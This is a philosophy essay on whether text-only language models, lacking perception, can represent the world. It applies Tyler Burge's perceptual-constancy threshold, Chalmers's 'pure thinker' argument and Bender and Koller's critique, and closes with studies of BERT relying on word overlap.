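# Can AI systems without perception represent the world? Perceptual constancy as a threshold for language models, multimodal models and robots

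## What is the perception-based threshold of representation?

Perceptual constancy is the capacity to perceive a thing, or one of its properties, as the same even as the sensory stimulation it causes changes. For example, a dinner plate looks round when seen from an angle, although the image it casts on the eye is an ellipse. Psychologists have tried to explain such capacities since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The philosopher Tyler Burge drew on their work in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) to argue that states which represent the world first appear in nature with perception, and that constancies separate perception from mere sensitivity to the surroundings. If he is right, there is a threshold for representation that some systems cross and others do not, however useful or complicated they are. Language models are a new kind of case for this claim, because a model that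 handles only text has no senses and yet produces fluent sentences about the physical world.

### Representation and accuracy

In Burge's sense of the word, a state represents when it presents its subject matter as being some way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. Its veridicality conditions are how things must be for it to be accurate. The belief that the kettle is on is true if the kettle is on, and a visual perception of a cube an arm's length away is accurate if there is a cube at that distance. Burge uses "true" and "false" only for states with the structure of a proposition, such as beliefs, and calls perceptions accurate or inaccurate; "veridical" covers both. Some mental states have no veridicality conditions, and Burge gives pains and tickles as examples in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014). A toothache has a cause,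 but it is not in itself correct or incorrect about anything.

One can talk as if almost anything had veridicality conditions, as Burge points out in *Origins of Perception*, an essay translated into Portuguese by Barcellos (2026) in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*. Someone might say that an organism's DNA represents its body more or less accurately, or that a planet's orbital state represents its normal path around the sun. In these cases, the accuracy comes from the person giving the description. Burge reserves the word "representation" for states that have veridicality conditions as part of the kind of state they are. His evidence that a state is of this kind is that the best scientific explanation of it has to mention its accuracy or error. He thinks vision science gives such explanations, unlike the sciences of DNA and planets.

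### The same light from different surfaces

The proximal stimulus is what reaches a system's input surface, which for sight is the light on the retina. The distal cause is the thing or property in the world that produces this stimulus, such as a table or the table's shape. The earliest states of the visual system register only the proximal stimulus, and many distal causes could produce the same one, a problem called underdetermination. For example, infinitely many three-dimensional scenes would give the same projection on a flat surface.

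Lightness, the shade that a surface appears to have between black and white, gives a case with simple arithmetic. The relevant property of the surface is its reflectance, the fraction of the incoming light that it sends back. The light that leaves the surface towards the eye is then

light reaching the eye = reflectance × illumination.

Suppose a sheet of white paper has a reflectance of 0.8 and lies in a room with 100 units of illumination. It sends 0.8 × 100 = 80 units of light to the eye. A lump of coal with a reflectance of 0.05 lies in sunlight of 2,000 units, so it sends 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 units. The coal sends more light than the paper, yet the paper looks white and the coal looks black. A device that ranked surfaces by the light they send would rank the coal as whiter than the paper.

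The eye receives only the product of a surface's reflectance and its illumination. Eighty units of light could come from a reflectance of 0.8 under 100 units of illumination, from 0.4 under 200, or from 0.05 under 1,600, so the light alone cannot determine either value. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, cite 1948 work by Wallach to show that, in a suitable context, any given amount of light from a surface can make it look any shade from white to black.

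Context also helps, because the ratio between the amounts of light from two surfaces under the same lamp doesn't depend on how bright the lamp is. If the paper lies on a dark desk with a reflectance of 0.1, the desk sends 10 units and the paper sends eight times as much, and this ratio stays the same when the lamp is dimmed. However, ratios alone give only relative lightness, since surfaces with reflectances of 0.4 and 0.05 would also yield 8 to 1. Ganson and colleagues describe one proposal for solving this problem, the anchoring theory of Alan Gilchrist and his co-workers, in which the highest amount of light in the scene counts as white. If a sheet of white paper lies next to the coal in the sun, the paper sends 1,600 units and the coal sends 100, so the coal comes out at a sixteenth of white, which is black.

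The same rule explains both correct perceptions in ordinary scenes and illusions in unusual ones. If a hidden lamp in a dark room lights only a lump of coal, the coal is the brightest thing in view, so the rule makes it look white. Burge calls such regularities formation principles. They describe how the processing runs, and the perceiver need not know or apply them. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews relays his comparison with the solar system, which moves in accordance with Kepler's laws without representing them.

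### Registering without representing

Burge contrasts this with information registration. A state registers information about something when it correlates with that thing to a relevant degree. Often the thing also causes the state, and often the correlation serves a biological function. Registration is very common. Plants register light, paramecia register chemicals, and a water pump registers the level of the liquid. Many biologists and psychologists call such states representations, and Burge accepts the word as long as no one thinks it adds to the explanation.

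Some thermostats contain a strip made of two metals that bends as the air around it warms or cools. The strip's curvature and the thermostat's setting determine whether the furnace runs. The bending and the wiring explain everything the thermostat does, even when someone holds a candle near the strip. We could also say that the strip represents the room's temperature, and misrepresents it when the candle is near. But Burge holds that such ascriptions yield "no empirical illumination", because describing the strip as accurate or inaccurate doesn't help us predict anything more.

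He treats the amoeba in the same way, although he grants that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from its sensitivity to light up to human vision. He finds the break in how the two are explained. A complete explanation of a simple organism's sensing covers the stimulation at its surface, the principles by which its body weights and combines the signals, the correlations between its states and the environment, and the biological use of those correlations, without any mention of accuracy. An explanation of lightness perception has to include accuracy, because it is meant to explain how people come to see shades correctly and when they fail.

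Burge argues that accuracy and biological success are different standards. A perceptual state has the job, as he put it to Muñoz-Suárez, "to get something right, not to get something done". He therefore rejects theories along the lines of Fred Dretske's and Ruth Millikan's, on which the amoeba's state is in error whenever it fails to do its biological job. His example is an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. If the false alarms happen to build up the animal's strength and agility, its fitness may rise because of the detector's errors.

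Complicated processing is not enough either. Burge holds that salmon that cross an ocean by smell are registering, not perceiving, and he says the same of many animals that navigate by path integration. This is how an ant that has wandered out on a winding route can head home in a nearly straight line. Its body keeps a running total of its movements and turns. In some animals, the inputs to this total are the energy spent on each step and the strain in the joints at each turn. An animal that has gone three metres east and four metres north ends with a total that corresponds to a line of five metres back to the nest. The total correlates with distance and direction, its structure matches the structure of space, and the mechanism evolved because it gets animals home. Burge still denies, in the essay that Barcellos translated, that the total represents space, unless the inputs come from perception.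 He argues that if the inputs are only effort and strain, calculation cannot give them a spatial significance they lacked.

One may doubt this, because an ant that is picked up and set down ten metres away will run towards a place where the nest is not, and so seems to be wrong about where it lives. Burge's reasoning implies that the running total fully explains the misdirected run, just as the bent strip explains the furnace's behaviour. This sets a high bar for representation, since on this view an internal structure can mirror the world and guide successful behaviour without representing anything.

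### What constancies add

Burge holds that the ant's running total lacks perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a particular thing or an attribute as the same under large changes in proximal stimulation. A square pattern looks square from the front and at an angle. Bats locate objects by sonar even when different objects in the same place return very different echoes. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* (Coliva, 2012) gives the example of a white wall in uneven light, which looks the same white all over although the light from its parts differs. In each case the processing separates the effects of the circumstances of stimulation from what belongs to the thing, as the ratios above separated reflectance from illumination. Burge calls this separation objectification. The resulting state is about the wall, not the light on the retina, and it can be accurate or inaccurate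 about the wall.

*Reply to Block* (Burge, 2014) places the threshold within the visual system. The earliest visual states are caused partly by features of the environment, correlate with them, and have the function of doing so, but they do not have accuracy conditions as part of their nature. Perceptual states come later in processing and belong to constancies. They require no concepts or beliefs, and Burge attributes perception to bees and spiders. The threshold can also fall within a single sense. Tasting salt seems to register the salinity of food directly, without a constancy, while feeling where on the tongue a taste lies relies on a stable image of the body and does involve one. The criterion therefore applies to individual capacities, and a verdict on a whole animal or machine may be too coarse.

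According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge calls constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote an unhedged statement from the same page of the book, that constancies are both necessary and sufficient. Burge's essay in Barcellos's translation resolves most of this discrepancy. He explains there that sufficiency is trivial, because a perceptual constancy is by definition a perceptual capacity. Necessity is mainly an empirical conjecture about existing perceptual systems, based on the idea that where constancies are absent, scientific explanations don't need to mention accuracy. He leans towards a stronger view, that a capacity with no constancy at all could not count as perceptual, but he bases this too on how the sciences explain things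 and not on an analysis of the concept.

Both parts of the criterion need care when applied to machines. The evidence that constancy is necessary for representation comes from animals, so it only weakly supports a claim about every possible system. The claim that constancy is sufficient is less informative than it seems, because Burge defines constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same. An engineer who finds an internal state that stays the same while the inputs vary has found stability, which noise filters also have. To show that the state is a constancy in Burge's sense, the engineer would also have to show that it represents something.

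Ganson and colleagues object that once Burge counts steady perception of distance as a constancy, he has no clear way to exclude other kinds of stability, such as a drinker's steady detection of juniper in a gin as it is slightly diluted. Burge had already written that selectivity alone does not make a constancy. He held that constancies involve processing specific to particular attributes of the environment, whereas non-perceptual systems rely on general techniques such as weighting and averaging. His critics do not think this distinction separates constancies from other kinds of stability.

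The constancy criterion is also distinct from the claim about origins. In the abstract of his Lisbon lectures, *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2009*, Burge (2009) says that constancies mark objectivity and that a nontrivial role for veridicality conditions in explanation marks representation. The claim about origins joins the two. *O anti-individualismo de Tyler Burge* (2013) opens with a passage from Burge's 2010 book that says "Perceptual representation is where genuine representation begins," and Burge (2022), in *Perception: First Form of Mind*, still treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind. A claim about where representation begins does not settle whether everything that represents must have perception at its base.

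### A system with no senses

A text-only language model is a neural network whose training data, inputs and outputs are all text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers then transform these lists, and the numerical state of a layer while the network processes an input is called its activation. The network's final output is a probability for every token that might come next. During training on an enormous body of writing, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the network's internal weights to make that token more probable. Developers then usually tune the model further on human preferences, for instance by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the weights to favour the kind they choose. To write, the system picks a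 next token, adds it to the text and repeats. To find out what the activations contain, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read some variable off them. They might record the activations for thousands of sentences, train a probe to tell past tense from present, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about tense. In Burge's terms, this establishes a correlation, which the thermostat also has.

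Burge's criterion separates sensory states that represent from those that only register, and it is not clear that a text-only model has any sensory states. One could conclude that the model falls below the threshold, as a thermostat does, or equally that a criterion drawn from animal senses does not apply to it. In the second case, if the model represents anything, it does so in some other way. Readers can check whether the model's sentences about coal and paper are true, but the criterion does not settle whether any state inside the model is itself accurate or inaccurate about coal and paper.

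## Must all representation of the world rest on perception?

If a text-only model has no sensory states, we can't use the constancy criterion to decide whether the model represents the world, even if the criterion is true. Similarly, we can't use a rule that genuine coins must contain silver to decide whether a banknote is genuine.

Burge accepts representations that no constancy produces. *Reply to Block* discusses attributives, which are capacities to attribute a property, relation or kind to something, much as a predicate does in a sentence. The visual system produces attributives for shapes, which thought can also use, but the only attributives for economic recession are conceptual. The belief that a recession has begun is still true or false, so a belief can represent without being the output of a constancy. An argument that a text-only model cannot represent recessions, or tables, therefore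 needs a further premise about how beliefs depend on perception.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Yiling Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to have states that stand for something, that the system uses according to what they stand for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu argues that Burge's account does not answer this question because it begins with organisms that already sense, and explains how their sensing comes to represent objective things. Wu does not count this as a fault, since Burge is open about it. Wu calls the sensory states at the starting point "proto-representational", which is a doubtful reading of Burge, who thinks the earliest visual states only register. But Burge's account leaves Wu's question unanswered under either description. Wu leaves open whether language models have made the transition to representing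 at all.

### Three claims about perception

The origin claim, that representation first arises in nature with perception, is about the order of evolution. In *Perception: Where Mind Begins*, Burge places that origin in certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. This order doesn't show that all later representation depends on perception, just as the fact that powered flight first arose in insects doesn't show that aeroplanes depend on insects. Engineers built text-only models long after the first perceivers evolved, so a model that represented without senses would be consistent with the origin claim.

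Liang (2018), in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?*, argues that perception of the external world, and vision especially, is not the most primitive kind of objective representation. This would matter for the study of animal minds, but it would neither strengthen nor weaken the case that a text-only model can represent the world, because we can't infer what later systems need from whether perception came first.

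Burge calls perception the most primitive type of representation, which could mean that every other kind depends on it. This reading goes beyond a claim about the history of animals, and anyone who adopts it has to say whose perception the other kinds depend on.

The own-perception requirement is that a system represents the world only if its representations rest on its own perception, past or present. The word "past" allows for people who have lost their sight and still think about colours. A plausible version requires a thinker to have perceived some things and to have built its other representations on them. It can't require a thinker to perceive everything it thinks about, because then no one alive could think about Napoleon or the centre of the sun. A text-only model fails even this weaker version, unless taking in tokens is a way of perceiving.

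The shared-perception requirement allows the perception to be someone else's. It therefore does not exclude a text-only model, since people who perceive the world wrote most of its training text. But the requirement is only a necessary condition, and it is easy to meet. A photocopy of an eyewitness report also depends on the witness's perception, although the photocopier has no view about what happened.

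Only the own-perception requirement, then, excludes a text-only model outright.

### Does Burge require a believer to perceive?

In *Reply to Block*, Burge describes three levels of representation. The lowest level is perception, along with its associated short-term memory and anticipation. The middle level consists of cognitive states without concepts, such as an animal's mental map of its surroundings, which takes its input from perception but is no longer tied to sight or touch. The highest level consists of states with the structure of a proposition. His examples of primitive states at this level are perceptual beliefs, which put what perception delivers into a form a thinker can reason with. For example, someone who sees a red ball may come to believe that the ball is red, and infer that it is not the blue one she lost.

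In this picture, the other levels draw on perception. But the dependence Burge describes in detail concerns what we represent through our senses. Using vision alone, a person can represent something as a piano only by visually attributing a shape or some other simple feature to it. It doesn't follow that every belief about pianos must start with someone looking at one.

Burge's anti-individualism holds that most representational mental states are the states they are partly because of the individual's relations to a wider environment. In his interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez discuss several such relations, including some that are not perceptual. Causal relations to the physical environment underlie perceptual states and perceptual beliefs, and they often matter for other states "because so much of our mental life depends on perception". Relations to other people, "whom we rely on for connection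 to the environment", underlie some of our understanding of concepts. For beliefs in logic and mathematics, the main relation is successful representation of the subject matter. The phrase "so much" leaves room for mental life that does not depend on perception, and Burge's point about relying on others is close to the shared-perception requirement. But he is describing human beings, who perceive the people they talk to.

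According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that a thinker can meet the conditions for thinking of water as water through causal contact with water, by picking up the concept from others, or by theorising about it. Someone who had never come across water could therefore still think about it. Yet the entry also describes beliefs about such things as water and sofas as parasitic on basic perceptual categories, in ways that no one fully understands. Both claims could be true of a person who learns about water from others and has perceived plenty of other things, but they leave open whether a being that has perceived nothing could think about water.

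Burge's 2010 book states a more general principle, that empirical representations of the environment depend partly on causal relations between the environment and the individual. He regards this as necessarily true and knowable without experiment. The principle is weaker than the requirement that a system have perception of its own, since many causal relations are not perceptions. A flood, for example, can affect a text-only model's weights through witnesses, newspapers and training. The principle therefore excludes the model only if some restriction is placed on which causal routes count.

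A theory of how propositional thought arises might supply that restriction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge has been working on one but has published only some preparatory work. In the interview and the reply to Block, he does not say whether a being that had never perceived could have beliefs about the physical world, so it would be a mistake to say that he holds or rejects the own-perception requirement.

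### Beliefs about particular things

Burge's 1977 paper "Belief De Re" seems at first to offer a way to argue for that requirement. It concerns a distinction that the philosopher James Openshaw introduces with two cats in *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports*. Someone who looks at Leonard the cat and thinks "He is tired" has a thought about Leonard in particular. Someone who wonders about the first cat born at sea, whichever cat that was, is using a description that one cat fits, but could have had the same thought if that cat had never existed.

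Philosophers call a belief like the one about Leonard *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". On Burge's account, concepts alone do not fix what such a belief is about. It also contains an element that works like a pointing finger, as in "that red sphere". A *de dicto* belief is conceptual through and through. Openshaw takes an example from W. V. Quine to show the difference in logical notation, where ∃x means "there is something, x, such that":

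Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

On the first line, Ralph thinks that there are spies, as most of us do. On the second, there is a particular person whom he believes to be a spy.

Burge argued in 1977 that anyone who has de dicto beliefs must also have de re ones, but that a being could have de re beliefs without de dicto ones. A thought experiment of Peter Strawson's, which Openshaw mentions, gives one reason to think that descriptions need support from de re beliefs. Suppose the universe contains two regions that are alike in every detail. Any description in purely general terms that fits a cat in one region also fits its double in the other. A thinker who had nothing but such descriptions could not have a thought whose truth depended only on what happened in its own region. To have one, it would need something like "that cat" or "here".

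Burge does not accept that de re beliefs always come from the believer's own perception. If they did, a text-only model would have none, because it does not perceive. It would then have no de dicto beliefs either, because whoever has de dicto beliefs also has de re ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge already allowed for de re attitudes outside the empirical realm in 1977, and he returned to them in later work. His general definition of 2009 requires that the thinker refer to the thing without describing it, and have the competence to attribute properties to it immediately, without inference. The definition does not mention perception, so a thinker might have a de re attitude toward a number.

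The second step is also too strong for physical things. Burge defines "autonomous" de re thought, and he added that word to set aside cases in which one person relies on another for perception-based reference. He accepts that such reliance can be de re. His 1977 thesis therefore requires a thinker to have direct thoughts about something, but those thoughts need not come from the thinker's own senses.

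A defender of the own-perception requirement could answer that people who rely on others still have to hear or read what they say. In his work on testimony, Burge once held that a person could be justified in believing what someone said without any support from perception. He later called this a large mistake, because the hearer has to perceive the words. But his correction concerned what entitles us to a belief, and it leaves open whether a being that took in words in some other way could have a belief at all.

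### Chalmers's pure thinker

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers argues against the sense-thought thesis, a claim close to the own-perception requirement. The thesis holds that, necessarily, any being that thinks can sense or once could. Critics of language models often rely on something like it when they argue that the models don't think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires them.

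The sense-thought thesis covers all thought, including thought about numbers, whereas the own-perception requirement covers only representation of the world. The thesis also requires only sensing, which is less demanding than perception in Burge's sense. Chalmers counts a being as sensing if it has inputs from its environment, sensory experience, or picture-like representations. By this standard, an amoeba and a text-only model both sense. Chalmers chose this broad standard to be fair to the thesis, because the less sensing requires, the harder it is to find a thinker that lacks it. A thinker that could not sense even in this way would also lack perception in Burge's sense.

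Chalmers uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no imagery. The philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case in the eleventh century. A man comes into existence all at once, fully grown, with his eyes veiled. He floats in air that he cannot feel, with his limbs spread so that they don't touch each other. Avicenna thought that this man would affirm his own existence, but not that of his limbs or anything outside him. Chalmers points out that the floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has sight and touch but isn't using them, and he may still feel the position of his body. The case suggests at most that a person can think without using the senses.

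Real people do not supply a better example. Writers sometimes mention Helen Keller, but she could touch, taste and smell, and she was not born deaf and blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human being with no working senses from birth would never come to think at all. He turns instead to artificial systems, such as the one in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, which gradually wakes up and starts thinking without having any senses. We can imagine a similar system with no imagery either, which begins by working out sums. The argument then runs as follows:

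1. On first consideration, a pure thinker is conceivable.
2. What is conceivable on first consideration is possible, unless something defeats the inference.
3. Nothing that we know of defeats it here.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

The most important kind of defeater would be a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that every actual case of thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. We might then identify thinking with that state, as we identify water with H2O, and say that the system in the story only does something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and he thinks a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. He also finds no convincing candidate for the hidden essence.

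On one view, strong concept empiricism, all concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. This is plausible for the concept *red* but much less so for *two*. Chalmers reads the psychological evidence as showing that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who defends the strong view about humans, allows that an AI system might have non-sensory concepts.

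Strong externalism is the view that all thought consists partly in relations to the environment. Chalmers finds it plausible that the concept *water* requires such relations, as Hilary Putnam argued. He also thinks Burge made a good case that a person can possess any concept, even *two*, through relations to other people, by deferring to them about its meaning. But neither argument shows that a thinker who defers to no one needs an environment to think that two plus two is four. Chalmers replies similarly to the view that all thinking involves the body or its movements. Perhaps some thinking does, but it is hard to see why arithmetic should.

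These replies all offer exceptions to the claim that *all* thought requires perception. They have less force against someone who holds only that thought about the physical world requires it. That person can accept the example of the system that does sums, and can point out that Chalmers finds externalism plausible for concepts like *water*. To refute the own-perception requirement, Chalmers needs a pure thinker that also has thoughts about the world.

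### What a pure thinker could think about the world

Chalmers believes that a pure thinker would have many such thoughts. It could have the concepts of an object, a property, a cause, a law and a self, none of which seems to need the senses. It could combine them into the thought that something other than itself causes its thoughts, or that there are several quantities related by certain laws. If it could introspect, it might look for patterns in its own thinking and test hypotheses about what causes them. These thoughts would be true or false because of things outside the thinker. In Burge's terms, they would have veridicality conditions. If a pure thinker could have such thoughts, the own-perception requirement is false.

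The range of these thoughts is narrow. Chalmers accepts that a being without senses could not fully possess concepts such as *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It would be like Mary, the scientist in the thought experiment who has learned all the physical facts about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen red. It would also lack a full grasp of concepts such as *walking* and *dancing*, and it would know space as a mathematical structure but not as we perceive it. It would have no perceptual demonstratives, so it could not think "that cat" about a cat in front of it. Arguably, it could not have the concept of a particular person such as Barack Obama either, but at best a description of someone with certain characteristics. Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker who could also talk would get round this last limit by picking up names from others. He concludes that pure thinkers' thoughts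 about anything outside their own minds would mostly be about structure.

The formula for light from a surface, reflectance times illumination, shows how little this may amount to. A pure thinker could suppose that there are three quantities, *a*, *b* and *c*, such that *a* = *b* × *c*. It could not think of *a* as light, or of *b* as what makes paper white. Distance, speed and time fit the same formula. Further laws connecting these quantities with others would rule out many alternatives, and Chalmers can say that a rich enough structural theory would fit only light. But in Strawson's doubled universe, even a complete theory would fit both regions equally well.

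Introspection would help here, because it would let a pure thinker think "whatever is causing *this* thought" and so pick out a cause in its own region rather than the matching one in the other. Such a being would also seem to conform to Burge's 1977 thesis, since it would have a direct attitude towards one of its own thoughts and could refer to the rest of the world by describing how it relates to that thought. Chalmers says that without introspection, a pure thinker arguably could not use demonstratives for any part of the concrete world, though it might use them for numbers.

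### Can conceivability settle what representation is?

A follower of Burge has reason to object to the argument's second step, from conceivability to possibility. Burge calls perception "a natural psychological kind, recognized in a mature science". If representation is also a kind whose nature science discovers, then what we find conceivable may only reflect how little we know about it. A chemist in 1700 could have conceived of water without hydrogen, and could not have named anything that defeated the inference to its possibility, because no one had yet found hydrogen in water. Chalmers's rule would have led the chemist to conclude that water without hydrogen was possible. Chalmers acknowledges this risk and describes his own arguments as far from conclusive.

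This objection gives a follower of Burge reason to doubt that pure thinkers are possible, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The mature science that Burge relies on is a science of perception. No comparable science has shown that thought has a hidden essence involving the senses. Nearly all the thinkers we can study have senses, so it would be hard to tell whether the senses are essential to thinking or merely accompany it.

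A Burgean can't dismiss judgements about imaginary cases altogether either, because Burge's most famous argument depends on them. He imagines a man who believes, wrongly, that he has arthritis in his thigh. He then imagines the same man, physically unchanged, in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, so that what he says is true. Burge judges that in this community the man has no thoughts about arthritis, and concludes that what we think depends partly on our surroundings. However, it is fair to trust our judgement about this man more than our judgement about a pure thinker, because he is an ordinary person in a slightly different community, whereas a pure thinker would be a kind of mind that has no known example.

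By Burge's standard, a state represents when the best explanation of it has to mention its accuracy or error. This suggests another way to deal with schminking. If scientists could not explain what a machine with no senses does without saying that some of its states are true of the world and others false, those states would represent, even if nothing else about the machine resembled a human thinker. If the machine's mechanism and its correlations with the world explained everything it did, the states would only register, however easily we could imagine the machine thinking. Because the standard refers to accuracy and not to senses, researchers can apply it directly to a text-only model. Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent a language model from thinking, and does not argue that any of them thinks.

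## What are the proximal stimulus and the distal cause for a model that only reads text?

To apply Burge's standard to a text-only model, we need to know what its states could be accurate or inaccurate about. Visual states are accurate or inaccurate about the distal cause, such as a white surface, and not about the light on the retina.

The proximal stimulus for a text-only model is the sequence of tokens it receives. The writer's handwriting, tone of voice and surroundings never reach the network, and two documents with the same tokens are the same input. As the model writes, it adds its own words to the sequence, so it causes part of its own input.

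The distal cause is harder to identify. Suppose Ana looks at her table and types "The cup is left of the plate" to a friend. Her keystrokes caused the tokens, her wish to tell her friend something caused the keystrokes, and she had something to tell because she saw the cup and the plate. Adams and Maher begin their essay with a passage by the philosopher John Haugeland that applies here. He says that what we recognise is always something definite, but that we can equally well take a response as a response to any of several things.

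### What lies behind a sentence

The nearest candidate for the distal cause is the process that produced the text, such as Ana's typing or a program printing a log. Every text has such a process, and training favours models that track it, because the language, genre and spelling habits behind a text help to predict its next token. The text also underdetermines the process, since an eyewitness, a novelist and a copyist could all produce the same sentence. But a state that tracked only this process could be accurate about Ana's typing without being about her cup.

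Another candidate is the writer's intention. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people can use them to evoke:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains pairs (*e*, *i*) of an expression and an intent. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. Some sentences make sense only in light of the speaker's intent. For example, in "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that "a Napoleon" is a pose with one hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth, because speakers can lie or make mistakes. If Ana has mixed up left and right, a state that tracked her intention would be accurate about what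 she meant but still leave us wrong about her table. Some text also has no intention behind each line. When a weather station records 12 degrees, the air temperature explains the number much better than the designer's intentions do.

The situation a text describes is the candidate distal cause that bears most directly on whether a model represents the world. It makes the sentence true or false, and it often explains why people who have never met write the same thing. Thousands of writers place the Eiffel Tower in Paris because it is there. But the link between a situation and the words about it is much looser than the link between a surface and the light it reflects. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the suggestion that a model's states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates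 with coconuts near the speaker. He replies that words are often "radically decoupled" from the things they refer to, because we talk about things that are absent, past, future, false or fictional. How often people write something is also a poor guide to how often it happens. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on Bender and Koller's argument, describes reporting bias, the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Readers may well see "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk".

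According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that if a perception is accurate, the thing perceived must have caused it. A sentence, however, can be true even if what it describes did not cause anyone to write it. "There will be an eclipse tomorrow" can be true because astronomers worked it out from earlier observations, although tomorrow's eclipse did not cause them to write it. So in vision the distal cause of an accurate state is also its subject matter, but a model that traced every sentence back to its causes would often end up with something other than what the sentence is about.

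### One arrangement in several wordings

Ana could also have written "The plate is right of the cup", or the same thing in French. The table below compares three sentences with her original, "The cup is left of the plate", assuming the viewpoint stays the same.

| Sentence | Words shared with the original | Same arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| The plate is right of the cup | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| La tasse est à gauche de l'assiette | 0 of 7 | Yes |
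| The plate is left of the cup | 7 of 7 | No |

A system that compared sentences by their words would judge the third sentence closest to the original, because it shares every word, even though it describes a different arrangement. It would also treat the sentence that shares no words with the original as the least similar, even though it describes the same arrangement. A system with constancy for arrangements would respond to the first two sentences as it does to the original, and differently to the third.

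The opposite problem arises when one sequence fits several situations. "The bank was closed" could be about a branch with its doors locked or a stretch of river where anglers may not fish. The next few words usually help. If the sentence continues "so she could not cash the cheque", the riverbank is unlikely, much as the surroundings of a grey patch help to settle its lightness. Without such help, a reader can still rely on the more common meaning. Similarly, as Adams and Maher explain, vision relies on the fact that table-like objects rarely change shape, so we see a table of constant shape even as its image changes.

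But choosing the right sense of "bank" does not identify which bank was closed. The sentence fits thousands of branches on thousands of days, and "The cup is left of the plate" fits any table laid that way. Burge holds that perception is always of particular things. When Ana looks at her table, the light comes from one cup, and her perception is of that cup even if there is an exact copy next door. A model that receives a sentence without the sentence's history has no comparable way to single out a cup.

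### Constancy or synonymy?

A system might also group the sentences correctly without representing any arrangement. Suppose someone who knows no English learns that "X is left of Y" and "Y is right of X" are interchangeable. She could match such sentences without knowing that they concern space, and a bilingual word list would let her include their French translations. Burge requires constancies to involve processing specific to particular attributes of the environment. A rule for exchanging words is not specific to space, because the same kind of rule links "older than" with "younger than".

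A change of viewpoint makes a harder test. Ben sits opposite Ana and writes "The cup is right of the plate", while a guest at the end of the table, on Ana's right, writes "The cup is behind the plate". All three are correct. To see that they agree, a reader has to take into account where each writer sits and separate the effect of the seat from the arrangement of the table. This is much closer to seeing a plate as round from different angles. Exchange rules covering every possible pair of seats would amount to a geometry of the table. If a model's internal state stayed the same across descriptions from many seats, and changed when someone moved the cup, a list of synonyms would explain that pattern poorly.

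This would still not settle what the state was about. It might stand for the arrangement, or only for something that all the sentences have in common. We have seen that stability is not enough for representation, and this applies to stability across languages as much as across lighting conditions.

### How far does wording matter to models?

Translation gives some evidence that text alone contains enough structure to match sentences across languages. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems from 2018 that learned from separate collections of text in two languages and were trained only to model the language. They concede that if these systems became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their view that form alone cannot teach meaning. But they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. This extends the worry about exchange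 rules to an entire language. A good translation shows that the system preserves something across the two sentences, but that could be information about cups or only about English and French.

Examining a model's internal states does not settle this by itself either. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, training leads a model to give nearby vectors, or lists of numbers, to tokens that appear in similar contexts. This helps to group words with related meanings, but "left" and "right" also appear in very similar contexts, and swapping them changes the arrangement a sentence describes. A constancy therefore requires that a model's states for two sentences describing the same thing be close together, and that they differ from its states for sentences that use similar words to describe something else.

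Some early models relied heavily on wording. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words. Bender and Koller report two studies of it:

- Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When they added altered examples that negated one part of the original, its performance fell to chance.
- McCoy and colleagues studied tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. They found that BERT relied on shortcuts such as the overlap in words between the two. On examples designed to defeat these shortcuts, it did significantly worse than chance.

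The second result shows how a model could make a mistake about the table. If it relied on word overlap, it would treat "The plate is left of the cup" as following from "The cup is left of the plate", because both sentences contain the same words.

Allyson Ettinger's tests, described in *To Dissect an Octopus*, show a similar problem with the word "not". For "A robin is a ___", BERT's top five predictions were *bird*, *robin*, *person*, *hunter* and *pigeon*. For "A robin is not a ___", they were *robin*, *bird*, *penguin*, *man* and *fly*. Adding "not" reverses which words make the sentence true, but the top two predictions only changed places. The essay suggests, more charitably, that BERT's training rewarded it for predicting words that people write, not words that make sentences true. A model could represent robins as birds and still do badly on this test.

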